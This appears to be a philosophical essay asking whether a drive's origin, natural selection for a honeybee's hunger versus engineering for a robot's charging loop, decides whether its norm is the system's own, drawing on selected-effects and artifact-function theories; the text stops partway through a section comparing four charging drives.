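# Evolved and engineered needs: does the origin of a drive decide whether it is the system's own?

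## Drives, needs and the comparison of insects with robots

A drive is an internal state that registers a departure from some target condition and pushes a system to correct it. Hunger and thirst are familiar examples in animals. Engineers build similar states into machines, most often to keep a battery from running flat. Philosophers, biologists and roboticists disagree about how much the two kinds of drive have in common, and much of the disagreement is about their origin. Natural selection shaped animals' drives without a purpose, whereas people chose what machines' drives should be. On one view, an animal's needs are therefore its own, while a machine's needs only reflect what its makers wanted. The question has some urgency because some scientists now attribute experiences to insects based on how insect brains work, and engineers can build robots that work in a broadly similar way.

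### The control loop

A drive of this kind has four parts: a target, a sensor that tracks the present condition, an error (the gap between the two) and an action that tends to close the gap. When a honeybee is low on sugar, her body registers the shortfall, flowers likely to hold nectar become attractive, and she flies to them and drinks until the shortfall is gone. If a robot's battery is at 20% and its target is 60%, a gauge measures the charge, the controller computes an error of 40 points, and the robot drives to its dock and stays there until the gauge reads 60%.

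The philosopher Colin Klein and the biologist Andrew Barron report in *Phenomenal interface theory* (2025) that signalling cells adjust the output of the mushroom bodies, a learning centre in the insect brain, so that food cues attract an insect only when it is short of food. Flies can learn about food only when they are hungry. A foraging bee also has to choose between nectar and pollen, monitor her own energy, avoid predators and decide when to go home, all at once. The value of a flower to her depends on whether she is hungry or her colony is short of something.

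Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, give the loop a mathematical form that covers several variables together. Write $h_i$ for the present level of a variable such as blood sugar, and $h_i^*$ for its set point. In the simplest version the drive is the straight-line distance between where the body is and where it should be:

$$d(H)=\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i^*-h_i)^2}$$

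The reward from any outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it. For the robot at 20% charge, the drive is 40. Charging to 30% cuts the drive to 30, giving a reward of 10. Charging ten points past its target of 60% would give a reward of minus 10, just as food gives an overfed animal a negative reward. If an animal is 40 units short of food and 30 short of water, its drive is 50. A meal that removes the food deficit leaves a drive of 30, giving a reward of 20. The same meal would give a reward of 40 if the animal were not thirsty. Thirst therefore lowers the value of food, and Yoshida and colleagues point out that experimenters have observed such competition between needs in behaviour.

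The arithmetic does not require a living body. *Hedonic quality or reward* describes a robot with two variables, energy and hydration, each running from 0 to 100 with a set point of 100. Both deficits grow by 0.1 every quarter of a second. If each deficit starts at 20, the robot "dies" after 3 minutes 20 seconds unless it finds both food and drink in time. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) describes a motivational signal that it likens to hunger. The signal has two terms, the missing fraction of the battery's charge and the time elapsed on the mission, each multiplied by a weight. The first term is reasonably like hunger, but the second has little to do with anything the robot lacks and is included because someone wants the job finished.

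So the loops can match part for part without showing where the set point comes from. The equation above takes the set point as given. Yoshida and colleagues call it optimal for the organism, but the distance would be the same if the set point were arbitrary, or even lethal. An engineer chose the robot's set point of 60%, perhaps because that covers an afternoon's work. No one chose a set point for the bee, which may not store a number at all and may only have a physiology that works against shortfall.

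In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) ask whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and, separately, whether its criteria of success arise from the system or come from outside. A machine that steers towards a set point does evaluate itself in a limited way, since it registers from moment to moment whether it is getting closer, but its criteria come from outside. They say the same of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The program can judge a whole course of action by its results, but a designer wrote the rule that sets the rewards. Yoshida and colleagues would move that rule inside the agent's body, where it depends on internal deficits. This does change how the machine works, but it leaves open who or what fixed the level at which a deficit begins.

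### Drive, need, function and norm

A system can also have a resting point without having a norm, which is a non-arbitrary standard by which a state or an activity can succeed or fail. The term implies nothing moral here. A marble released on the side of a bowl rolls back and forth until it settles at the bottom, but it has no norm, and nothing is wrong with it while it is still rolling. When a bee starves or a robot goes dead in a corridor, something does seem to have gone wrong.

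A need is a condition that must hold for a system to continue or to do what it is supposed to do. Yoshida and colleagues use "need" for the deviation from the set point, which is closer to what the sensor picks up than to what the system requires. A function is what a part or a state is for, as opposed to what it merely happens to do. For example, the function of a heart is to pump blood, although it also makes a thumping sound.

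In a well-fed bee or a well-maintained robot, all of these occur together, so it takes unusual cases to distinguish them. Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, start from the fact that animals are drawn to substances such as cocaine and morphine, which have no nutritional value, so the drive exists without a matching need. A proposal for self-driving cars creates such a drive deliberately. A car built to keep its internal states in balance might stay parked, so *The need of a self for self-driving cars* (2024) suggests lowering the battery level that the car perceives whenever someone enters a destination. If the trip will use 30% of the charge, the car registers 30% less than it has, plus an extra margin, and sets off to correct a deficit that does not exist.

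A system can also have a need without a drive that tracks it. *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics* notes that few studies of artificial agents address operating temperature or the condition of the engine. A robot with a battery gauge but no thermometer can burn out its motor on the way to the dock without any internal state registering the danger. An unfelt drive is different, because the body still tracks the need. Solms and colleagues mention a lecturer whose bladder may fill throughout a long talk but who notices it only at the end, when relief is possible.

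A trait can perform its function without serving the needs of the animal that has it. A worker bee's sting is for defending the colony, but a worker that stings a mammal usually dies. Norms are also distinct from needs and drives. If a robot's battery gauge is stuck at 60%, it is faulty even when the battery happens to be at 60%, the robot lacks nothing and no drive is active.

### From the midbrain to the robot

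An argument about consciousness made the comparison between insects and robots pressing. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker had placed the basis of human consciousness in the midbrain, an old structure beneath the cortex that brings together information about the outside world, the body's motivations and the choice of action. Barron and Klein (2016), in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*, extended this idea to insects. Birch (2022), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, sets out the steps of the argument: In vertebrates, midbrain mechanisms that model the moving animal in its environment are enough for consciousness. Insects have a region that does the same job, the central complex, which draws on several senses and sends its output to the motor system, so it should be enough too.

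In *Insect consciousness*, a reply to their critics, Klein and Barron (2016) take from Merker the idea that the chief function is the ability to integrate sensory, homeostatic and motor information into a single model. Homeostatic information concerns the body's internal balance, such as hunger, thirst and temperature. Part of their evidence comes from human patients, in whom damage below the cortex does far more to abolish the capacity for experience than damage to the cortex. They draw a conclusion about that capacity and leave open what a given insect experiences at a given moment, but they add that if an animal is conscious at all, there can be no serious debate about whether it gets hungry.

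Most neuroscientists would resist the first step, the brainstem hypothesis. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* calls it "a distinctly minority view" in research on humans, where the usual opinion is that the upper brainstem enables conscious experience but is not its seat. In *Insects join the consciousness fray* (2016), Merker broadly agreed with extending the hypothesis to insects.

Adamo (2016), in *Subjective experience in insects*, considers Klein and Barron's definition of subjective experience so liberal that one could use it to argue that some modern robots have experiences. For example, one could cite a robot that chooses a route to its dock by combining camera images, a record of its own movements and a reading of its charge. If that sort of integration is enough for experience in a bee, it would also seem to be enough in the robot. Cruse and Schilling (2016), in *No proof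 for subjective experience in insects*, also extend the comparison to robots, and they doubt that insects need an integrated model of space and time to navigate.

One can accept that the robots have experiences, stop claiming that bees do, or find a relevant difference between them. Klein and Barron look for a difference. In their 2016 reply, they insist that any function offered as a basis for experience should be fairly closely tied to specific biological problems and to the way evolution solved them. The functions they mean arose when organisms began to move around under their own control. They are restricting which functions count, not claiming that a robot's needs belong to somebody else.

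Nine years later, Klein and Barron give a more specific answer. They suppose that a particular transformation, π, turns sensory input, bodily state and stored values into a common format for comparing possible actions. Room-cleaning robots probably do not carry it out, even if what they do can be described in the same abstract terms as what the bee does ("self-location", "world-mapping"). Klein and Barron judge a system by how it solves the problem, and they apply the same test to the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose drives mostly run in parallel and inhibit one another without passing through any common format. They describe the theory as "not bound to biological systems" and leave it to future research whether any machine performs the transformation. A robot that did would pass the test regardless of who had chosen its targets.

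### Whose need is it?

Someone who wants to include the bee but exclude the robot could also reply that the robot's needs are not its own. Several writers make similar claims about machines in general. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, in *Robot says*, holds that computers cannot have needs, cravings or desires, and that robots will not take over because they could not care less. Harvey (2024) observes that developers have overwhelmingly framed AI as tools for people to use, and that such tools have no motivations of their own. Rafiee and Sutton say that machines lack their own standard of success, which in an organism arises from the work of maintaining itself. *Enacting Plant-Inspired Robotics* makes a similar distinction and groups plants with the organisms that have their own agency. On the view it describes, a robot has no intrinsic agency, however tightly it couples perception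 to action, unless the coupling serves the robot's own survival.

Using any of this against Adamo requires a further argument, and some of the reasons offered are better than others. Conscious Entities' *meh bots* (2018), which comments on Boden's lecture, accepts that no current computer has anything quite like human motivation, but objects that Boden never convincingly explains why computers could not have it.

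Solms and colleagues think a machine can have needs of its own. Their artificial agent lives in a very simple virtual world and must balance three distinct needs, which they call intrinsic. They argue that a language model loses nothing when it gets something wrong, whereas their agent "moves toward its own oblivion" if it misjudges how to meet its needs. But the research team gave the agent those needs, so Rafiee and Sutton could accept every detail of the design and still say that the standard came from outside. The two sides need not contradict each other, because "own" can mean at least three things here.

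A norm is a system's own *in source* if it does not depend on anyone else's purposes. The bee's need for sugar qualifies because natural selection has no purposes, though selected-effects theories try to explain how it can still set a standard. The robot's 60% does not qualify because it depends on what an engineer wanted, and a different engineer might have chosen 40%.

A norm is a system's own *in benefit* if meeting it is good for the system itself. Solms and colleagues give the example of a burning building, where a lack of oxygen is bad for the animal trapped inside but not for the universe. Sugar is good for a starving bee, though the nectar she carries home for the colony is a less clear case. Whether charging is good for the robot depends on whether anything can be good or bad for a robot, which we can't settle by showing that it has a control loop.

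A norm is a system's own *in upkeep* if it is set by what the system must do to keep itself in existence. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) similarly defines a homeostatic drive as the process that makes a self-producing agent act to avoid losing its integrity. A bee that runs out of sugar dies and her body starts to break down, whereas a robot that runs out of charge only stops and can be recharged later. The robot's target of 60% charge may not even mark a danger, since it might run perfectly well at 20%.

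Some roboticists want to narrow this gap. *Mind the matter* discusses a proposal by Man and Damasio to build robots from soft, fragile materials, with bodies that stay viable only within a narrow range of states. EcoBot-II, which *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics* describes, gets its energy by digesting insects in microbial fuel cells, whereas most robots rely on a user to change or charge the battery. This makes it a little closer to a bee in upkeep, but not in the source of its need, because its makers decided that it should feed itself. Enactivists, who explain mind through the self-maintenance of living things, would require more even for upkeep. The definition of autonomy quoted in *Enacting Plant-Inspired Robotics* requires a system to regenerate the constraints that make it what it is, including part of its own boundary, and a robot does not do this by digesting insects.

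The three senses can apply separately, even in ordinary cases. An engineer who sets a cut-off to keep a robot's battery from draining to the point of damage bases the target on what the robot must do to last, but the target is still the engineer's. The standard for a worker bee's sting doesn't depend on anyone's purposes, and meeting it neither benefits the worker nor helps keep her alive. Relief from a harmless itch is good for an animal, but the animal would survive without it.

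## How natural selection gives a drive a standard

No one decided how much sugar a bee should carry, so if her hunger can succeed or fail, the standard must come from something other than anyone's intention. Many philosophers think it comes from natural selection. On the selected-effects theory, a trait's function is roughly the effect for which natural selection favoured the trait in earlier generations. Philosophers usually credit the theory to Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan, who arrived at it independently in the early 1980s. However, Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, finds an early form of it in papers the French philosopher Edmond Goblot published in 1899 and 1900.

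### How an effect can explain its cause

Biologists often explain a trait by something useful it does. For example, they say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. This is puzzling, because a zebra must have stripes before they can deter anything, and an effect can't produce its own cause. In later work, Garson explains how selection resolves the puzzle. Today's zebras have stripes because stripes kept flies off their ancestors. Striped zebras therefore left more offspring than stripeless ones, and the offspring inherited the stripes.

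*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) turns this pattern into a definition. Very roughly, an item has F as a direct proper function if it is a reproduction of earlier items (such as a copy or a copy of a copy), if those items did F thanks in part to properties it shares with them through copying, and if it exists because they did F. This "because" is causal and historical, as when a cellar is damp because it rained last week. A series of items connected by copying is called a lineage. Tools and other products can also have derived proper functions, which they get from whatever produced them.

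Copying and causing are not quite enough to give something a purpose. In the water cycle, evaporation leads to rain and rain to more evaporation, so each stage helps to bring about later stages like itself, but a puddle isn't for evaporating. Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, therefore also requires that the lineage survived because of a correlation between the trait and the effect. A correlation needs negative cases as well as positive ones, which in practice means that some competitors lacked the trait and did worse.

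*Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander, 1991) defines proper function for biology alone. A part's proper function is to do whatever parts of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the part. Inclusive fitness is an animal's success in passing on its genes, both through its own offspring and through relatives it helps. Neander presents this as an analysis of what biologists mean by "function", whereas Millikan wants a theoretical definition, like "water is H<sub>2</sub>O", which can be correct even if most people who use the word have never heard of it. The fact that William Harvey worked out what the heart does two centuries before Darwin is therefore no objection to her view.

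### What selection favoured in the bee's hunger

Starving a forager honey bee lowers the sugars in her blood and raises octopamine, a signalling chemical, in her brain. *Regulation of forager honey bee appetite independent of the glucose-insulin signaling pathway* suggests that blood sugar serves as a gauge of her energy state, which changes quickly over a day of flying. Dopamine also rises, and *CYP9Q1 Modulates Dopamine to Increase Sugar Responsiveness in Honeybees (Apis mellifera)* identifies it as what makes a hungry bee want food. Akülkü, Ghanem and colleagues (2021), in *Age-Dependent Honey Bee Appetite Regulation Is Mediated by Trehalose and Octopamine*, call appetite regulation "an important function necessary to maintain energetic balance". This describes what hunger does for bees now, but finding its selected function requires looking at what it did for their ancestors.

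The hunger loop is copied genetically, through genes that a worker inherits and that build the loop as she develops. But workers typically have no offspring, so her lineage runs through queens and drones. The past workers whose hunger mattered were mostly her ancestors' daughters rather than her ancestors. Neander's wording covers this case because it requires only that hunger of this type contributed to the ancestors' inclusive fitness. When workers in an earlier colony ran low on sugar, hunger sent them to food, they lived to make more trips, and the colony had more food to live on and raise young. Any colonies whose workers became hungry too late would have lost foragers and left fewer descendants. Hunger almost certainly helped earlier colonies, but its selection over worse versions is a reconstruction, since nobody observed it.

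So hunger has several functions. Millikan doubts that any biological device has just one, because each effect helps to bring about the next. The bee's hunger makes sugar attractive, which gets her to drink. Drinking restores her blood sugar, which keeps her flying and so helps feed the colony. Hunger can succeed at an early step and fail at a later one, as when it leads a bee to a flower that another insect has already emptied.

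Only some of hunger's effects are its functions. Animals have always inherited hearts that thump as well as pump, but only the pumping kept their ancestors alive. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, explains why counting survivors can't settle such cases. Polar bears with warm coats are also the bears with heavy coats, so both groups have the same average fitness. To say that there was selection *for* warmth and only selection *of* weight, one has to find out which property caused the bears' success. Similarly, hunger makes a bee easier to train with sugar water in a laboratory, but this didn't help her ancestors, so it is an accident of hunger and not one of its functions.

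García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, object that some versions of the theory can't make this distinction. If any reliably inherited effect counts as a function, so does the red colour of heart muscle. They are right about those versions, but Neander's definition excludes the colour, because redness didn't cause selection to favour the genes for hearts.

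The theory also needs a limit on how far back to look. Without one, flight would count as a function of ostrich wings, because the ostrich's ancestors flew. García-Valdecasas and Deacon describe two ways to set the limit. Peter Godfrey-Smith defines a trait's function by the effects that explain why selection has recently maintained it. Paul Griffiths counts only the last evolutionarily significant period, which is one long enough for the trait to have started to degenerate if it contributed nothing. Hunger easily meets both criteria, since a lineage of foragers without it would not last long.

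### When hunger fails

On this theory, a trait can have a function that it can't perform. Garson says that a trait's history determines whether it has a function, while its present dispositions determine whether it can perform it. Suppose that a mutation in *CYP9Q1*, a gene that affects dopamine and the wanting of food, leaves a foraging bee with no appetite however low her sugar falls. Her hunger loop is malfunctioning, because it descends from loops that sent starving bees to food and it can't do the same for her. It would still be malfunctioning if a beekeeper fed her by hand and she came to no harm.

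Her condition is also unusual, but its rarity does not make it a malfunction. Garson mentions the "faeder", a form of the male ruff (a wading bird) that looks like a female and makes up about 1% of males. Its odd features have functions despite being rare. Failure can also be common. Millikan points out that a typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate, although that is what the display is for. If a pesticide shut down hunger in every bee in a valley, the condition would be common there, but every bee's drive would still be malfunctioning.

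A drive can also fail without being faulty. A starving bee may search for food in a freshly mown field. Nothing is wrong with her hunger, but the conditions that let it succeed in the past are missing. According to Sullivan-Bissett's *Malfunction Defended* (2017), Millikan came to think that nearly all failures are like this and that true malfunction is very rare, if it happens at all. Someone who agrees with Millikan might attribute the mutant bee's trouble to abnormal conditions inside the bee. The mutant bee's hunger would still have failed to meet its standard, but the fault would lie in those conditions.

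### Buller's weaker version

Buller argues that hunger can have a function even if it never outcompeted an alternative trait. On what he calls the weak theory, a trait has the function of producing an effect if the trait is hereditary and earlier instances of it contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors by producing that effect. The strong theory, which he attributes to Neander and Millikan, adds that the trait must at some point have varied among organisms facing the same environment, and that those with the trait must have done better because of the effect.

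The two theories give different results when a trait never had a competing variant. Buller imagines a hereditary trait that helps make eggs or sperm and that, by chance, no mutation ever produced an alternative to. The trait contributes to every reproduction in the lineage, but under the strong theory it has no function. He thinks this is more than a logical possibility. Field studies have found selection for many features of body shape but for few physiological traits and almost no biochemical ones, probably because physiological and biochemical traits vary less.

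This matters for the bee because hunger is a physiological trait with biochemical parts. Suppose that early bees differed in how strongly they responded to low sugar but all used the same molecule to detect it. On the strong theory, the strong response has a function but the molecule doesn't, though the response is useless without the molecule. On Buller's version, both have functions. Some useful traits still have none, because a trait can have a function only if genes could vary it. A flying fish needs weight to fall back into the water, but no gene could make a fish weightless, so having weight is not hereditary in his sense and has no function. A particular weight, such as 7.6 pounds, could have one if it affected how well the fish glides.

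Neander argues that selection explains more than Buller allows. Suppose a trait requires three mutations. If selection has already spread the first two through a population, only one more has to occur, which is far more likely than two occurring together. Selection therefore helps to explain how the complete sequence arose. Buller replies that selection only made the sequence more likely to arise somewhere in the population, which doesn't explain why a particular animal has the trait. He thinks inheritance and the trait's contribution to ancestors' fitness are enough to explain that.

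His case is persuasive for parts like the gauge, but it loses some of the contrast with competitors that Millikan uses to explain why functions resemble design. Neither version makes the standard for hunger depend on anyone's purposes.

### Whether selection supplies an "ought"

The philosopher Robert Cummins rejects even the explanatory half of the theory. In *Neo-teleology* he argues that a trait's function does not explain why the trait is present, and that supposing otherwise trivializes natural selection. He had argued earlier that an animal has a heart because of its genetic program, which goes back to chance mutations. Millikan answers that nothing has a single cause. If selection favoured hearts for pumping, at least some ancestors survived or had offspring because their hearts pumped. Today's animal would not exist without those ancestors, so the pumping of their hearts is among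 the causes of its heart.

That reply seems right, but explaining why something is there doesn't show that it has a function. Garson discusses a beach where the softer rocks wear away until only hard ones remain. Hardness explains why the remaining rocks are there, but a rock that eventually crumbles has not malfunctioned. Paul Sheldon Davies raises the same kind of doubt about living things. He asks why the process that preserved a trait should impose a standard of performance on later instances of it. Perhaps selection only sorts hearts into those that resemble the successful ones and those that don't.

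Davies also argues that malfunction is impossible on the theory's own terms. Sullivan-Bissett presents this argument as a dilemma about which items belong to a functional kind. If the kind includes every variant, even those that selection weeded out, the theory gives functions to the wrong things. If it includes only items with the property that selection favoured, a heart that can't pump isn't a member, so it can't count as a malfunctioning heart.

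Sullivan-Bissett replies that much of this depends on an extra assumption, that an item leaves its functional kind when it loses the favoured property. Davies gives no reason why a heart that pumped for forty years and then became diseased should leave the kind. Defects present from birth are harder to account for, because the item never had the property. For these, Sullivan-Bissett proposes that an item belongs to a functional kind if it descends in the right way from items that selection favoured for the effect and also has one of a range of physical structures associated with the kind, including some that don't work.

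People with Holt-Oram syndrome, for instance, have mutations in a single gene, *TBX5*, that often leave holes in the wall between the two sides of the heart. Such a heart is similar enough to ancestral hearts to count as a defective heart, but a shapeless lump of tissue would not. The boundary is vague, but some vagueness is reasonable. This part of the reply is needed for the bee with the *CYP9Q1* mutation, because she never had a working appetite. The simpler part is enough for a bee that lost her appetite to a pesticide.

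Sullivan-Bissett does not try to answer Davies's wider claim that there are no norms in nature. Other defenders respond mainly by defending a weaker kind of normativity. When Garson calls functions normative, he means only that a trait with a function can fail to perform it. Millikan uses "norm" for any measure from which something can depart, and she gives the example of saying, on the evidence of the evening sky, that it ought to be sunny tomorrow.

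The weather example makes the claim look weaker than it needs to be. If it rains when a forecaster predicted sun, the forecaster was wrong, but the sky has not failed at anything. A selected function can also apply where success is not the usual outcome, as it does to mating displays that mostly fail. It can't, however, give anyone a reason to act. The history of hunger doesn't oblige a bee to eat, and Davies is right if that is the kind of "ought" he finds missing. The standard is still not arbitrary, because the past effects of hunger determine what counts as its success, and an observer with other interests can't change those effects.

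### The honeybee's sting

Meeting a standard of this kind could still be bad for the animal. When a honeybee worker stings a mammal, its elastic skin traps her barbed stinger, which tears away from her abdomen. According to *Division of labour during honeybee colony defence* (Ramirez-Moreno, Galizia and Nouvian, 2025), the stinger keeps pumping venom into the wound and releasing alarm pheromone, a scent that marks the intruder and draws more bees to sting it. The worker may keep harassing the mammal for a while, but she will die of the injury. She could instead have raised the alarm from safety by running back into the colony and spreading the scent there.

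Selection can favour a sting that kills the worker because it helps her relatives. In *Appetite for self-destruction*, Shackleton, Al Toufailia and colleagues (2014) state that self-sacrifice evolves in worker insects when it raises their inclusive fitness more than a defence they would survive. A worker usually has no offspring to lose, and her nest holds the queen, the brood and the food stores. When her sting kills her, it has therefore still done what selection favoured stings for. A worker born without barbs would survive because her sting slides out cleanly, but the sting would be defective if selection favoured detachment because it delivers more venom and keeps the alarm going.

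An urge to act can be fatal to a bee, just as using its sting can. Shackleton and colleagues waved felt flags at the nests of stingless bees, which defend themselves by biting, and then pulled on the biting bees' wings with forceps. The bees could let go and fly off, but 83% of those in *Trigona hyalinata* held on until they had suffered fatal damage. Whatever keeps their jaws shut seems to be working as selection shaped it.

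García-Valdecasas and Deacon conclude from the worker bee's sacrifice that functions depend on a contribution to some beneficiary, here the colony or the lineage. In their view, selection only preserves traits that were already beneficial. Biologists sometimes treat a colony as something like a single organism, as the title *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms* (Strassmann and Queller, 2007) suggests. If the colony is the organism, it can survive a worker's death, and her sting serves its good. But the same reasoning applies to her hunger, which keeps one of the colony's foragers flying. That reasoning would make sugar good for the colony without showing that it is good for her.

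Selection can also favour things that harm the whole organism. Buller describes the segregation distorter, a gene in fruit flies. In a male with one copy, it disrupts the sperm that carry the other version of the gene, so it is present in 95–99% of his working sperm. Males with two copies are sterile or die before they can breed. Disrupting sperm explains why the gene persists, so on the simplest version of the selected-effects theory this is its function. Godfrey-Smith excludes this function by requiring that a trait contribute to the fitness of the larger system that contains it, and Buller thinks Neander and Millikan intended something similar. But fitness consists of survival, fertility, number of offspring and success in mating, so an animal can have high fitness and still live a short and miserable life.

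Millikan can accept all of this. She took the word "proper" from the Latin *proprius*, "one's own", and she denies that it implies anything good. The standard for a selected drive is the bee's own in the sense of where it comes from. Hunger usually keeps a worker alive, and being alive may well be good for her, but selection favoured her hunger because of what living foragers did for their colonies. Showing that sugar is good for the bee herself would require an argument about what makes things good for bees.

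## How a designer gives a drive a standard

The purpose of the robot's charging drive looks much easier to establish than what selection favoured in the bee's hunger, which takes some reconstruction. We can ask the engineer, who wanted the robot to go to its dock when its charge fell below 60%. This relies on a view that Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, calls intentionalism. It holds that the function of an artifact, meaning a thing that people make or shape, depends on the purpose its maker had in mind. Eaton thinks this is the dominant view among philosophers who discuss the functions of artifacts at all, but argues against it.

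The view accounts for failure, since a robot that stops working in a corridor has not done what its maker meant it to do. It can also define "maker" broadly. Koslicki (2023), in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, describes a related view about what kind of thing an artifact is, in which its "author" may be its designer, inventor, builder or producer. Some versions of intentionalism also include its users.

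### Where the maker's intention falls short

Eaton objects that it would take "magic or something like it" to get a goal out of someone's head and into an inanimate object. Intentionalists don't have to accept this, because a function could be a relation between the object and its maker. Similarly, a bicycle can belong to someone without anything being added to the bicycle.

Unintended functions are a more serious problem for the view that a designer's intentions determine what a thing is for. Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, imagines toolmakers who try out various shapes over many generations. One shape works better because it balances the tool, so people copy it more than the others until it becomes the norm. The balance explains why the tool has that shape, though perhaps nobody ever noticed it, let alone intended it. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of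 Artifact Function*, gives the example of a totem pole that strengthens a group's identity although nobody in the group intended it to.

Makers can also be wrong about what their inventions will be for. Edison expected people to use the phonograph to take dictation, play talking books for the blind and preserve the last words of the dying. According to Eaton, Edison resisted its use for music, but that soon became its function.

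Intentionalism also leaves a gap because it explains the drive's standard by appealing to another standard, that of the intention, which can itself succeed or fail. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, warns that it is easy to forget that the purposes of minds need a natural explanation too. Millikan's theory offers such an explanation.

### From natural selection to the dock

In Millikan's rough definition, an item has a derived proper function if it is produced by a device that already has that function and normally performs it by producing items of this sort. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, illustrates this with Millikan's example of the honeybee's waggle dance. A bee that has found nectar dances in a way that corresponds to where the nectar is, and other bees fly there. The functions of the mechanism that produces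 her dances are to produce a dance that corresponds to the nectar's location, thereby get other bees to fly there, and thereby bring in nectar.

Suppose the nectar is in a place that no bee has ever danced about. No earlier dance sent bees to exactly that spot, so this dance can't have a direct proper function of doing so. It still has the derived function of sending them there, because that is the next thing the mechanism should achieve once it has produced the dance. Roloff sets three conditions:

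1. The producer has two functions.
2. It performs the second by first performing the first.
3. It made the product in something close to the way that led to success in the past.

The product then gets the second function, but not any other function the producer has. A waterfowl's feathers keep it warm and afloat, but neither job is a step towards the other, so anything the feathers produced in keeping the bird warm would not be for floating.

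The robot's standard traces back to the human capacity to form intentions and act on them. Capraru argues that people have intentions today partly because their ancestors survived by fulfilling theirs, and not normally by failing to. If so, the capacity's function is to produce intentions that bring about whatever they represent. What they represent varies with a person's situation, just as a honeybee's dance varies with the location of the nectar.

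An engineer keeps finding robots with flat batteries in corridors, so she intends them to go and charge when they fall below 60%. Her intention has the function of bringing this about, even though none of her ancestors wanted anything of the kind. It does so by leading her to build a charging loop, which then gets the robots to their docks. Because she builds the loop as a step towards docking, docking is its derived function. By the same reasoning, any error the loop registers has the derived function of getting the robot to close that particular gap between its charge and 60%.

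On this theory, design is one kind of etiology, or causal history. The bee's hunger has its function because of what earlier hunger did, the charging drive has its function because of what earlier intentions did, and selection is part of the history of both. Millikan says that she needs evolutionary theory to show that screwdrivers have proper functions, just as she needs it for kidneys. Haidemariam (2026), in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, remarks that etiological accounts carry over only imperfectly to artificial systems, because people engineer the selection there. That is a problem for a theory that requires selection among the machines themselves, but Millikan's derived functions require only that selection shaped the capacities of the people who built them. This does not settle whether a standard acquired this way is second-class.

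Capraru doubts that direct and derived functions are the same kind of thing. A chameleon has mechanisms whose function is to hide it by producing colours that match its surroundings. Capraru argues that someone could accept this and still deny, without contradiction, that the pattern now on its skin has a function. Derived functions would then be a separate clause Millikan added to her theory. Roloff replies that derived functions only redescribe functions that selection has already supplied. On this view, saying that the green pattern is for hiding the chameleon means that its colour-changing mechanism should hide it by producing a match, and that the chameleon is now sitting on something green.

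Roloff's reply is convincing for the chameleon. Capraru thinks such a reply fails for a pen, because a pen may be made decades before anyone writes with it and matches nothing in particular at the time. But a new pen does match the plan its makers were following, and the charging loop matches its engineer's plan if it was built correctly.

*Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) questions Millikan's claim that "no interesting theoretical line can be drawn" between biological purposes and intentional ones. The paper accepts that intentions and the neural mechanisms behind them may both have proper functions, but denies that this is the only reason intentions are purposeful. The charging drive would have the same function whether or not the paper is right. If it is right, the engineer's aim could give the drive a standard directly, and evolution would explain only how creatures with aims came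 to exist.

### Functions from a history of copying

Another etiological approach leaves the maker's mind out of the definition. Eaton introduces it with animals that people breed. Basset hounds have long ears because breeders once wanted dogs that could track small game, and the ears help trap scent. People in the United States stopped hunting with Bassets long ago, but breeders still select for long ears because buyers find them cute, so the ears now have a different function.

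Eaton thinks ordinary artifacts get their functions in much the same way. The first forks had two widely spaced prongs, for carving and serving. Later versions had three and then four tines, and people kept making them because they were better for carrying food to the mouth. A table fork is therefore for spearing food and carrying it to the mouth, even if someone uses it only to scrape burnt pans. By the same reasoning, a charging drive is for charging if earlier drives of its type kept robots charged and people kept making them for that reason.

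Philosophers who favour this approach disagree about how closely it should follow biology. Griffiths keeps the idea of competition but allows a design to compete with alternatives the designer only imagined. Beth Preston, in *Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective*, argues that selection and fitness are the wrong concepts to take from biology, and that philosophers should look at how people reproduce and use things. Artiga's umbrella example supports playing down competition, since an umbrella would be for keeping off the rain even if no other model had ever existed. Buller made a similar point about traits that never had a competing variant, and it is even more persuasive for designed things, because people often keep making a thing simply because it works.

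### Two attempts at a single account

Artiga combines intention with copying. A paradigm case of artifact function must meet two conditions. People have reproduced things of that type partly because they had a certain effect, and someone with control over the thing designs it, produces it or intends to use it for that effect. If only one condition holds, the function is marginal. A hammer meets both conditions. An amulet against the evil eye meets only the condition about intention, because no amulet has ever warded off an evil eye. A totem pole meets only the condition about copying, and a rock that happens to block the wind meets neither. Because the condition about intention requires control, someone who decides at home that the Eiffel Tower is a giant bird's nest does not give it a new function.

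Capraru looks for one definition of function that also covers organisms. In this definition, something has the function of producing an effect if the causal explanation of its origin sets a norm that it should produce that effect and thereby contribute to the "homestates" of whoever or whatever originated it. A homestate is a condition that a system tends to reach from many starting points by adjusting to disturbances, as a homing pigeon reaches its loft after wind blows it off course. A marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl has no homestate, because it makes no adjustments of its own.

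A charge of 60% is a homestate of the robot in this sense. Capraru grants that sophisticated artifacts can have homestates but doesn't consider this essential to their functions. The drive's function depends on the homestates of the people who made the robot. A thing can have several originators, and therefore several functions. For the public authorities, a bridge may be a way to create trade, and for some politicians, a way to win votes.

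### Four charging drives

These theories agree about most familiar artifacts, so it helps to vary the charging drive in ways that pull intention, copying and use apart.

The first drive is a prototype with a completely new design. The engineer builds only one, and it never gets the robot to the dock. The second drive is in the thousandth unit of a model that the company keeps making because its charging drive works.

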